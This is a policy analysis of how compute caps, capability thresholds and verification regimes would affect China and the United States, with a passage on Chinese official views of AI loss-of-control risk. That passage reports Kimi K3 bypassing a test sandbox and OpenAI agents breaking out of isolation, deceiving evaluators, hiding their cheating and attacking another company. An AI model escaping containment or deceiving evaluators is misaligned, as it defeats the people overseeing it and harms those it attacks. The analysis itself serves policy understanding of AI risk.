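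*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. CFR presents this as a reason to keep the export controls, because the chips would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American ones. Under a common ceiling, that same effect would be a reason to allow the imports.

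A ceiling combined with the present controls would therefore set the same limit for both countries but affect them unequally. China would have a legal right to 12 units but no way to get more than 4. Amodei's plan comes close to this because it combines a slower pace with tighter controls on chips, and its Chinese critics have a fair complaint about that combination.

Washington could use its export controls to enforce the treaty by agreeing to license chips for China up to the ceiling and no further. But an American president could still withhold the chips, so Beijing would want its own chip industry as insurance. A large Chinese chip industry would in turn make Washington worry that China could leave the treaty and race ahead.

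Officials in Beijing have reason to distrust a proposal to limit compute for safety, because they have already seen one compute policy turn into containment. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay on American policy in the Cairo Review, traces "compute governance" to researchers who wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. By its account, attention shifted to China in particular in 2021 and 2022, and the 2022 controls followed. The essay also argues that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, since no set of rules can work globally without China. Supporters of the controls would reply that China's safety talks with Western governments have continued throughout.

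American analysts sometimes describe the advantage openly. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security* (Center for a New American Security), writes that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". This is close to the fourth premise of the Chinese argument, that the leading power would write the rule. Egan was recommending a strategy to Washington, not discussing a treaty.

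### Caps on single training runs

A cap on the computation used in a single training run binds the companies that train the largest models, which so far have been American. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, and Moonshot about 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The first two figures are speculative, but the differences are so large that even substantial errors would not eliminate them.

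If a treaty had set the cap at 10^26 operations, xAI could not have trained Grok 4 as it did, while Alibaba could have made its run more than six times larger. A chip shortage would hardly have mattered, because 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples can perform 10^26 operations in about a month. China's new domestic cluster has that many chips, but they are weaker and would probably take longer.

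Models that use less compute are not necessarily far behind. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 and Grok 4 scored 147, with overlapping margins of error. Kimi came out four months later and used roughly a hundredth of the compute. Much of the American advantage in large training runs seems to have gone into reaching this level of performance first.

A cap on the compute used in a single training run is the clearest counterexample to the claim that limits lock in the American lead. It would block the use of compute in which the United States is furthest ahead of China, while leaving China free to grow.

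The leader would still have other uses for its chips. A company with many times the compute can run more experiments to find better methods, and it can use existing models to generate training data for new ones. The treaty would have to say whether the compute used to generate that data counts towards the cap. If it does not, an American company could spend 10^27 operations producing excellent data and then train a model on it within the limit. The treaty would also have to say whether a developer may train a model up to the cap, stop, and resume the next month under a new name.

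### Capability thresholds and pauses

A capability threshold could help or harm China, depending on where negotiators set it. If they set it above every existing model, American laboratories would reach it first and have to stop. Going by the recent record, Chinese laboratories would reach it perhaps seven or eight months later, which would end the American lead in permitted capability.

If a treaty set the threshold between the best Chinese models and the best American ones, its effect on the American lead would depend on how it treated existing models. A rule that made American companies withdraw their strongest models would immediately put the two countries level. If companies could keep their existing models and the rule prohibited only new ones above the threshold, the United States would have a permanent monopoly on the best systems.

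The choice of tests would raise the same question. DeepSeek's model was two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek preferred and eight months behind on CAISI's, so each side would have reason to argue for tests that set the limit where it wanted. But a threshold for one narrow danger, such as help with biological weapons, need not follow the general ranking of models. It would not restrict either country's factories or hospitals, and the order in which laboratories reached it would matter much less.

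A timed pause is harder to judge. If both countries stopped frontier training for a year and nothing else changed, American laboratories would still have their lead of several months when work resumed. But Chinese chip makers could use the year to produce more memory and better processors. That would favour China slightly, unless American data centres also kept growing, which would give the United States more chips when training resumed.

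Whether international licensing would preserve an American lead depends on who grants the licences. If the agency applied one published standard, licensing would resemble a common ceiling. An agency dominated by American officials could approve American projects and delay Chinese ones, and Beijing could accuse it of doing so even if it had good technical reasons for refusing a licence.

### What the limits leave untouched

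Limits on compute do not stop algorithms from improving. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so after two years one unit can do work that took eight at the start. In the worked example, China's frozen 2 units would do the work of 10 of today's units after about 19 months. China could therefore reach today's American level under a freeze, but American laboratories would have improved as well.

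Analysts disagree about whether the improvements spread evenly. Egan, like Parrack, expects an advantage in compute to compound. But followers have an easier task in other ways, because they can study published models, hire experienced people and use distillation. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, only a little more than four months after o1 came out. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to Egan.

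Arena can rank only models that the public can use, and CAISI's estimate of the American lead also compares publicly released models. Neither would capture a better model that a company kept in its laboratory and used for research. A treaty that restricted only the release of models would not prevent this. The Cairo Review warns that American companies and their government are moving towards closed development, which would make it harder for other governments to tell how close anyone was to a breakthrough. Beijing and Washington could each suspect the other of hiding a lead even where none existed.

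A cap on training also leaves out the large amount of compute that people use to run finished models. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, that country could run about seven times as many copies, which could matter a great deal for scientific research or cyber attacks. Of the limits on compute, only a national cap would cover this use.

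### What inspectors would need to see

Different limits would force the two countries to reveal different information. To verify a national cap, inspectors would need to count chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, and reports from cloud companies and developers on how much compute they use for training. They also describe monitoring that would show what kind of work a data centre was doing without exposing the data. They warn that any of these measures could leak sensitive commercial and strategic information.

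A registry would be particularly awkward for China because smuggled chips make up roughly a third of its AI compute, by Epoch AI's median estimate. An honest Chinese declaration would show Washington where these chips were and might help it trace the sellers. If the export controls remained in force, American officials could use the treaty's records to tighten them. China would probably want an amnesty for existing chips before it declared anything, and to grant one the United States would have to accept that the smuggling had succeeded.

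Chinese officials would also give up more secrecy than American officials. Researchers can use financial disclosures and capital spending to estimate how many chips the big American cloud companies own. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there was too little information. A full inspection would reveal details of Huawei's production, the state's computing network and perhaps military facilities.

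Even if both countries report their compute honestly, the unit of measurement can favour one side. Counting chips would treat a Huawei processor as equal to an Nvidia one several times as powerful. Counting rated operations would be fairer, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips achieve less of their rated performance than Nvidia's because the software is less mature. China could then use up its allowance while having less useful compute than the United States. A limit on how many chips may be linked together would be even worse for Huawei.

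Capability thresholds would reverse some of this. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it had rented because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. Chinese testers cannot do the same with a closed American model, so American companies would have to provide access that many Chinese companies already give to everyone. Testers would also have to examine models before release, when companies in both countries would have secrets to protect.

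Nobody has settled who the inspectors would be. A United Nations agency would fit Beijing's stated preferences but would need time to hire people who understand frontier models. The United States and China could arrange to inspect each other more quickly, but this would put the rival's engineers inside the world's most valuable data centres. Both governments might prefer to start by measuring electricity use remotely and checking sales records, which could reveal a huge undeclared data centre but probably not a single forbidden training run inside a declared one.

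### Earlier treaties

Governments have signed unequal limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan accepted 315,000 tons. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and settled for 60. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan also avoided an expensive naval race against a richer country.

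The treaty restrained battleships fairly well, but it limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, so the navies turned to building those. Resentment of the ratio grew in Japan, which gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China could conclude that a weaker power can gain from a fixed ratio if it receives something valuable in exchange, or that the ratio may become intolerable as the weaker power grows. Japan also had a much better ratio than China would get from a freeze on compute today.

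China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as discriminatory and as an attempt by the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly. Yet the treaty favoured China, which had tested a weapon in 1964, by recognising every country that had tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China joined in 1992 under the same basic terms, after its relations with the rest of the world had changed. An early Chinese objection to a treaty is therefore weak evidence of what China will do twenty years later, though a delay that long would matter in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

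The test-ban treaty is a closer match for a freeze. China carried out its last nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China had conducted 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, but it apparently had enough data for the weapons it wanted. This suggests that China may accept a limit once it has what it considers sufficient, even if it is still behind. It is harder to say what would be sufficient in AI, where a better model is useful for almost everything and last year's best system soon looks weak.

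The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries that used little of these chemicals delay the controls by ten years. In 1990 richer countries agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China joined the protocol in 1991. This is the closest precedent for an AI limit that is the same for every country but lets those behind the frontier keep advancing until they reach it.

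The comparison with the Montreal Protocol has limits, because refrigerants gave nobody a military advantage and substitutes became available. Cheating was also easier to detect from outside. Scientists later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace new emissions of a banned chemical to eastern China, but training an AI model leaves no similar trace in the air of neighboring countries. The protocol had richer countries pay poorer ones to stop using a technology, whereas a grace period for compute would require the United States to let its main rival acquire more compute.

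## Whether AI Plus depends on frontier models

AI Plus is mainly a programme for getting more factories, hospitals and offices to use AI models that already exist. Its 70 per cent target for 2027 measures only this adoption. A cap on the largest training runs would directly restrict only frontier development, the training of models more capable than any before, so on paper the NDRC and MIIT could accept such a cap and still meet the target.

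In practice, AI Plus might depend on frontier models if factories need better models than they can get today, or if cheap models improve only because frontier models do. Compute is a separate problem, since even cheap models need chips to run.

### How far AI has spread

MIIT's main adoption figure is "over 30 per cent", but reports differ on which firms it covers. In March 2026 the minister, Li Lecheng, said that over 30 per cent of manufacturing firms had put AI to use, according to CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026). A summary of the same briefing in Caixin (2026) applies the figure only to large manufacturers. In July an MIIT official again gave a figure above 30 per cent, but for major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The narrower versions are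 more believable, because small workshops usually adopt new technology late. These figures don't show whether adoption grew between March and July.

The figure may also include plants that barely use AI. If MIIT counts any use, a steelworks with one camera that spots scratches counts as much as a plant run largely by agents. In June CGTN (2026) reported that industrial agents covered over 70 per cent of business scenarios in "pioneer-level" smart factories, which had built up more than 6,000 specialised models. These are showcase factories, so they are a poor guide to the average factory.

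The first third of Chinese companies to adopt AI did so while China's best models were several months behind the best American ones. This is reasonable evidence that the early stages of AI Plus do not need the best model in the world, though these companies probably started with the easiest uses.

### What cheap models can do

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.7 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was the largest open-weight language model available at its release, according to Fortune (2026). Z.ai followed the same strategy with GLM-5.3. A JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi described both models as free to download and much cheaper to run than American ones. The bank thought the United States still led in capability, while China was competing "aggressively on cost, openness and distribution".

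The savings for customers are less clear. Axios described K3's prices as well below those of the premium models it was challenging, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* called its cost only slightly lower. A company that downloads K3 also needs the hardware to run it. Even at four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1,350 gigabytes. Huawei's 950PR chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI, so a factory would need 11 of them just to hold the model.

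Smaller models avoid most of that expense and are sometimes nearly as good. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested AI agents in cyber defence, including on a task in which each agent had to find a relevant report on a threat and explain the choice. On that task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96, GLM-5.3 scored 0.90 and Kimi K3 scored 0.86. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.93 with 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as K3, and would fit on a single Huawei chip. The task was one part of a longer test and the graders had no answer key, but finding the right document and explaining it is close to what many offices want from AI.

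*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that openness and low prices reinforce each other. Cheap open models attract users, whose work leads to improvements that attract more users. This loop needs a steady supply of useful models, but they do not have to be the most capable in the world.

### The download figures

Chinese officials and media often cite downloads as proof that the strategy is working. On 3 November the news site ifeng reported on the Chinese government's announcement about AI legislation and stated that Chinese open models had taken 17.1 per cent of global downloads in the past year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. Those figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) and cover models created between August 2024 and August 2025, so the "past year" had ended more than a year before the report.

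The later figures are much higher, partly because researchers counted different things.

| Count | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) |

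All three counts use data from Hugging Face, the American website where most developers share open models. Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day. They also put unaffiliated users and international online groups in their own categories, which together made up 57.6 per cent of downloads and so lowered every country's share. The 41 per cent figure is from Hugging Face (2026), and the matching American figure is from a summary, daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. China's share more than doubled from the first count to the second, but it went from having 8 per cent more downloads than the United States to only 12 per cent more.

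Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found a wider lead because they left out image generators and other models that do not produce text. Their count includes every request for a model's files, so automated software tests inflate it. They also report that Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers pay to use many companies' models, rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. The OpenRouter figures are better evidence of use, but they cover only open models on one service.

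No published study supports two larger download figures. In July, the MIIT official put total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. In August, Alibaba told reporters that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million for Qwen from November 2023 to March 2026. Alibaba's count may include downloads from other websites and of other kinds of models. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen, about twice the 151,448 in an August Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

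Even the best of these download counts is worldwide, so it is a poor measure of model use in Liaoning's factories. A Chinese company may get its models from a domestic site such as ModelScope, or download a model once and install it on a thousand machines. The counts are better evidence of which models people choose. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Training a model of that size usually takes far less compute than any cap aimed at the frontier would allow.

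### Where better models matter

Some parts of AI Plus demand more of the model. MIIT's manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 industrial agents, and CSET calls this emphasis on agents the plan's most notable feature. An agent carries out many steps in a row, and one mistake can spoil the whole job. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete a 20-step job without error about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per step, the figure rises to 82 per cent. A small improvement in the model can therefore determine whether a factory trusts the agent. Engineers can make a weaker model usable by adding checks and human approval, but this saves less labour.

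Science is the first of the State Council's six areas and probably the one a frontier cap would set back most. A hospital benefits from a model with the knowledge of good doctors, but a research institute trying to beat foreign rivals to a discovery has more reason to want the strongest model available. The NDRC has a more modest goal for the energy industry, where it wants AI for science to reach "real-world applications in key scenarios", in the wording of CSET's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025).

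A stronger reply is that a cap on large training runs would eventually slow progress on small models too. Today's cheap models are good largely because developers spent heavily on frontier models a year or two ago and others then learned to do the same for less. Developers also distill large models into small ones. American companies similarly build on large Chinese models. The coding company Cursor, for instance, adapted one for its Composer model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

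The delay would depend on where the cap is set. The 10^26 limit discussed earlier would leave Chinese developers room to improve for some time, and they would also keep finding more efficient methods. Moonshot claims that K3's design delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. A frontier cap would therefore probably have little effect on the 2027 targets, but it could matter a good deal by 2035.

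Chinese companies might worry about losing customers in the meantime. Developers' interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so a company that stops releasing better models soon loses its audience. But a cap that also bound American companies would slow competing releases and make price and reliability matter more. JPMorgan thought China was already competing on price and reliability.

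### The shortage of compute

Widespread use takes a lot of compute. AI companies measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. China's daily total rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures in Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026). Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering attributed much of the recent growth to agents.

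A rough calculation converts that usage into operations, the unit used for training caps. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time. If a model like R1 had processed all 140 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 10^25 operations (2 × 37 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^14). Chinese users would have used as much compute every day as the lower training cap in the earlier examples allows for an entire run. The true figure is probably lower, because many users choose smaller models.

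China's supply of computing power has not kept up with demand. Chinese companies were already rationing AI services in June 2024, when the video platform Kuaishou limited access to its video generator, according to Fortune (2024). Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the shortage had led major developers and cloud companies to slow services, restrict access and raise prices. According to an AI-generated digest published with the article, Zhipu, the company behind GLM, in January cut sales of its coding subscription to 20 per cent of their earlier level.

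DeepSeek then cut the price of its V4-Pro model to a quarter of its previous level, and the three big telecoms companies began selling monthly token plans, one of them for about 60 yuan. But the *Economic Daily*, a Chinese government newspaper, reported in September that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had all raised prices for computing services that year, some by more than 30 per cent. *The AI token takeover in China* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the dilemma companies faced between raising prices to ration scarce chips and cutting them to win users.

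American export controls explain part of the shortage. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports an analysis that found restricted access to high-end chips had become the largest cost burden on Chinese data centres. The Decoder's *China's AI suppliers can't keep up as critical component shortages hit production* reports that Chinese hardware makers were also short of components, and that one Shanghai investor doubted the component shortage would ease in 2026.

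At the same time, some Chinese compute sits idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software and poor scheduling for the underuse of weaker chips. At an industry meeting in November, Zheng Zheng of a Shanghai network company said that surplus and shortage coexisted, and that places with cheap power often lacked customers. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Xie's company sells compute and has an interest in saying so, but the rationing and price rises also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply.

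Officials have responded by adding more computing power. The city of Beijing planned another 50,000 petaflops in the second half of 2026, equal to about 50,000 of the chips in the earlier examples (Deng, *China, long seen as the world's factory*, 2026). Shanghai offers companies up to 40 million yuan for renting compute to develop and apply industrial models and agents, but at most 5 million yuan for using or installing someone else's model (Shanghai government, *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing*, 2026).

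### Which limits would hurt the programme

The ministries' own goals give them the clearest reason to oppose a cap on national compute. Companies are already turning customers away, and under a freeze any growth in AI use would have to come from more efficient models or from putting idle chips to work. China might gain a fair amount from both, but daily token use grew by 40 per cent in the first months of 2026 alone. A cap that counted every chip would also count idle hardware against China's limit.

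A cap on single training runs would harm AI Plus much less, and it might slightly ease the compute shortage. Developers use many of the same chips to train models and to run them. During the Spring Festival holiday, according to Caixin's digest, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work across departments to free up compute for its models. If a treaty stopped companies from making their largest runs, some of those chips could serve customers instead, unless the companies used them for smaller experiments.

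Such a cap would also spare the part of the market where Chinese chips sell best. China had to withdraw demands that companies use domestic chips for training, according to Tom's Hardware, but its chip makers are catching up in chips for running models. DeepSeek designed V4 to run well on Huawei's chips, which helped make the 950PR the first choice of China's largest technology companies, Tom's Hardware reported separately. MIIT would still object, because it also wants China to make high-end training chips, and a cap would shrink the market for them.

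A narrow capability threshold on biological weapons would restrict AI Plus very little, but officials would have to separate dangerous biological skills from useful ones, because the program covers biomanufacturing and drug discovery. A broad threshold on general ability would be harder to accept, since it would eventually stop the improvements that industrial agents need.

A rule against publishing the weights of strong models could do more damage to AI Plus than a rule against training them. Open weights let a factory install a model on its own machines and adapt it without asking anyone's permission. If Chinese developers could offer their best models only as a paid online service, their customers would have less control and might pay more. Such a rule would undermine the ministries' cheapest way of spreading AI unless it covered only a few dangerous models.

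A pause of six months or a year would probably not endanger the 2027 targets, provided companies could keep adapting and selling the models they already had. It would hurt MOST, whose work is research, more than the NDRC or MIIT. All three ministries still have a reason to resist a frontier cap, even where AI Plus gives them none, because the five-year plan aims for China to lead in AI.

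## The Chinese case for accepting some limits

Some writers in China's Party press, advisers to its internet regulator and scientists at its universities think frontier AI could escape human control. They want humans to stay in charge, and several want red lines, meaning things no AI system may do. None asks for a cap on compute in their main statements from 2023 to November 2026.

### Why China might want limits

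China would suffer from a loss of control over AI like everyone else, and its own plans increase its exposure. The NDRC wants AI in power grids and MIIT wants agents in factories, where a system that ignored its instructions could do a lot of damage. In August 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The saying that not developing is the greatest insecurity assumes that China will control what it develops, but further development could make the country less secure if it can't.

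An official who puts development first could answer that this is a problem for engineers, because a grid operator needs a reliable AI agent and a way to switch it off, and can get both without a treaty. Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, made a similar point in July, when its reporters wrote that making AI trustworthy was not meant to put shackles on its development.

That answer works less well for other countries' models. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI devoted its first briefing, on 21 September, to the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July. The agents broke out of isolation, deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, according to Qingzhou Radio and Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). No Chinese regulator could have stopped them. Since American laboratories are several months ahead, the first model to escape permanently would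 probably be American. An international agreement is one of the few ways Beijing could influence how Americans build it, which may be the best reason for a Chinese official to want a binding limit.

Those who put development first would reply that China can protect itself with fewer sacrifices by using shared warnings, which the NDRC already supports, and strong models of its own. The July attack offers some evidence that such models help. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But good defences and prompt warnings may not be enough against a model that nobody can shut down.

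China would also benefit from helping to write the rules early. Qing Yuan complains in the Party journal *Qiushi* that developing countries that arrive late have little say over the agenda, miss the drafting of standards and have to adapt to what others decide. The same could happen to China if the democracies agreed on frontier rules first, as Amodei proposed. Xi Jinping has told officials to "firmly retain the initiative" in the development and governance of AI, in David Cowhig's translation of an essay by the minister of state security.

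An official in the ministries might prefer to wait before accepting limits, because a country with more chips and better models can get better terms. But waiting helps only if China gains ground and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. The evidence that China is gaining ground is mixed.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The most authoritative warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. The author signs as Qing Yuan (青原), which may be a pseudonym, and gives no post or institution.

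Much of the essay covers familiar dangers. Qing Yuan describes fake recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities. Investigators had to trace the attacks through more than one country. In another case, a flaw in an open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting rules on reporting flaws delayed the response. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle such risks alone.

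Qing Yuan makes a much stronger claim about frontier models, writing that they already show signs of breaking away from human constraints (前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象). During an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, a system might develop goals that its makers did not intend, which could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan treats the signs of escape as fact and the threat to survival as a possibility, but gives no example of the signs.

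Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). Chinese scientists had given similar warnings for years, so his judgement is as much about the outlet as the words. *Qiushi*'s editors have to be fairly confident that the leadership will not object to an article before they publish it, so this one probably makes the subject safer for other officials to raise. Unlike a State Council opinion, the article does not order officials to do anything.

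#### Red lines without a definition

Qing Yuan's main proposal for a limit, made in a single clause, is that governments should draw safety red lines that nobody may cross (不可逾越的安全红线). In the same sentence, Qing Yuan asks them to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to release AI's full value for the real economy, so a planner at the NDRC could quote the sentence with approval.

Qing Yuan does not specify what the red lines would forbid, who would draw them or what would happen to a developer who crossed one. In the next sentence, Qing Yuan calls for laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, repeating Xi's July speech almost word for word. The red lines may be Qing Yuan's own addition. Xinhua's commentary on the speech quotes Xi on a safety "bottom line", a softer and more common phrase.

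Qing Yuan also wants each state to choose the rules that suit it instead of following a single regulatory template. This is close to MIIT's language about national conditions. It need not rule out a treaty, because governments could agree to ban a few kinds of behaviour and regulate everything else as they liked. But Qing Yuan admits that countries already disagree about where to draw ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and data. If countries drew these lines in different places, a dangerous model could come from whichever one had the loosest rule.

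#### Export controls as a safety problem

The ministries treat export controls mainly as an obstacle to growth and self-reliance. Qing Yuan adds that the controls make the world less safe. In this account, "certain countries" have repeatedly imposed unilateral controls and have bypassed the United Nations in favour of small groups. The great powers therefore trust each other less, which has delayed work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessments.

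This is partly true, because laboratories and governments that expect to lose access to technology have less reason to show each other their test results. Washington could reply that it does not want to supply chips for models that might threaten it, whatever the two sides share about safety. Qing Yuan does not make cooperation conditional on ending the controls, though a Chinese negotiator easily could.

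Qing Yuan is also concerned about inequality. The essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries account for 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture capital for AI. Qing Yuan wants poorer countries to receive computing power, training and simpler applications, so that AI does not create "new historical injustice". Freezing every country's stock of compute at its present level would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

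#### Starting with easy subjects

Qing Yuan would begin international cooperation with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster rescue and services that improve ordinary people's lives. Successful projects would build trust, and governments could then move on to harder subjects.

This fits badly with the warning about human survival. Qing Yuan complains that a single technical standard can take years to negotiate while the technology moves on, and an intelligence explosion could happen before a flood-warning project succeeds. A more sympathetic reading is that the two great powers can't agree on much now, and that a failed negotiation over frontier models would leave them trusting each other even less. Even so, a government that believed its own models were starting to escape control would presumably not put disaster relief first.

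An official who puts development first would find this timetable easy to accept, because it allows AI Plus to continue for years before anyone discusses a binding limit on frontier models.

### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a CAC magazine on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call for a slower pace. Chen listed six risks, and "loss of control" is not among their headings, though one might expect a minister whose ministry looks for threats to the country to worry about runaway AI more than an industrial planner would.

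| Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply |
| Cyber attacks | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make it easier to find flaws and chain attacks together |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign data mining, Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products, and agent tools that outsiders can take over |
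| Unequal technological development | Trade blacklists, technology controls, closed systems and monopolies over standards |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| War | AI that combines intelligence, helps commanders decide and identifies targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Most of these dangers come from people using AI, as when spies steal data, hostile groups spread rumours and armies choose targets. A red line against AI that copies itself would not help with any of these uses. The danger to China from unequal development is having too little advanced AI, and MIIT would agree.

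Chen's remedies also resemble the ministries' own. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister wanted more research on computing chips and software, and said China would "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers". In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

Chen differs in wanting more supervision as AI develops. Chen asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and faster work on laws covering research and development as well as finished products. A security review can delay a project, and a law on research could apply to a model before it is sold. An official responsible for growth might therefore object to the details, but Chen did not propose a limit on how capable models may become.

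In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) treats the warning and the refusal as two parts of Beijing's position. Chen's essay shows how an official can hold both views. If the worst dangers come from foreign governments with better AI, slowing development at home makes those dangers worse.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The clearest official descriptions of a loss of control come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Under the CAC's guidance, it has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. The framework guides companies and the drafters of standards but is not a law.

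The committee's language has become more urgent with each version. In 2024 its experts could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly and further than anyone expected, and they included "preventing loss of control" in a new principle. According to The Straits Times, a later expert interpretation on the CAC's website mentioned risks to human survival and the possibility of an "AI breaking loose".

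Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the 2025 change a "major leap" and, according to China Daily, said the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Outside China, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read that version as a comprehensive account of what technical experts and policy advisers believed, including their growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Their paper documented this concern a year before *Qiushi* took it up.

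#### What changed in 2026

TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. Its drafters include research institutes, companies and two bodies that specialise in cyberspace policy, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface states that AI has already begun to speed up its own progress, as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether this will outrun human foresight and control needs attention and vigilance (需要予以关注和警惕).

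Amodei had cited this process two days earlier as a reason to slow down. The drafters must have started work well before then, so they probably reached the concern independently. They also treated it as a current concern, whereas the 2024 version had discussed only what AI might do one day.

However, they drew a different conclusion from Amodei's. The main text opens by calling innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention the starting point and the goal. The two phrases are hard to rank, and each side of the Chinese debate can quote the one it prefers.

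#### Whether there is a threshold

The committee devotes one appendix to principles for grading risks and another to managing the risks of agents. Like the tiers in MIIT's ethics plan, these grades could in principle become a capability threshold. But CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports only that safety measures should match the level of risk. Neither CCTV nor Xinhua mentions an amount of compute or level of capability at which training or release must stop.

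China may not yet have the tests to enforce such a threshold. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre told CCTV News that the country still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, and China has proposed nothing similar.

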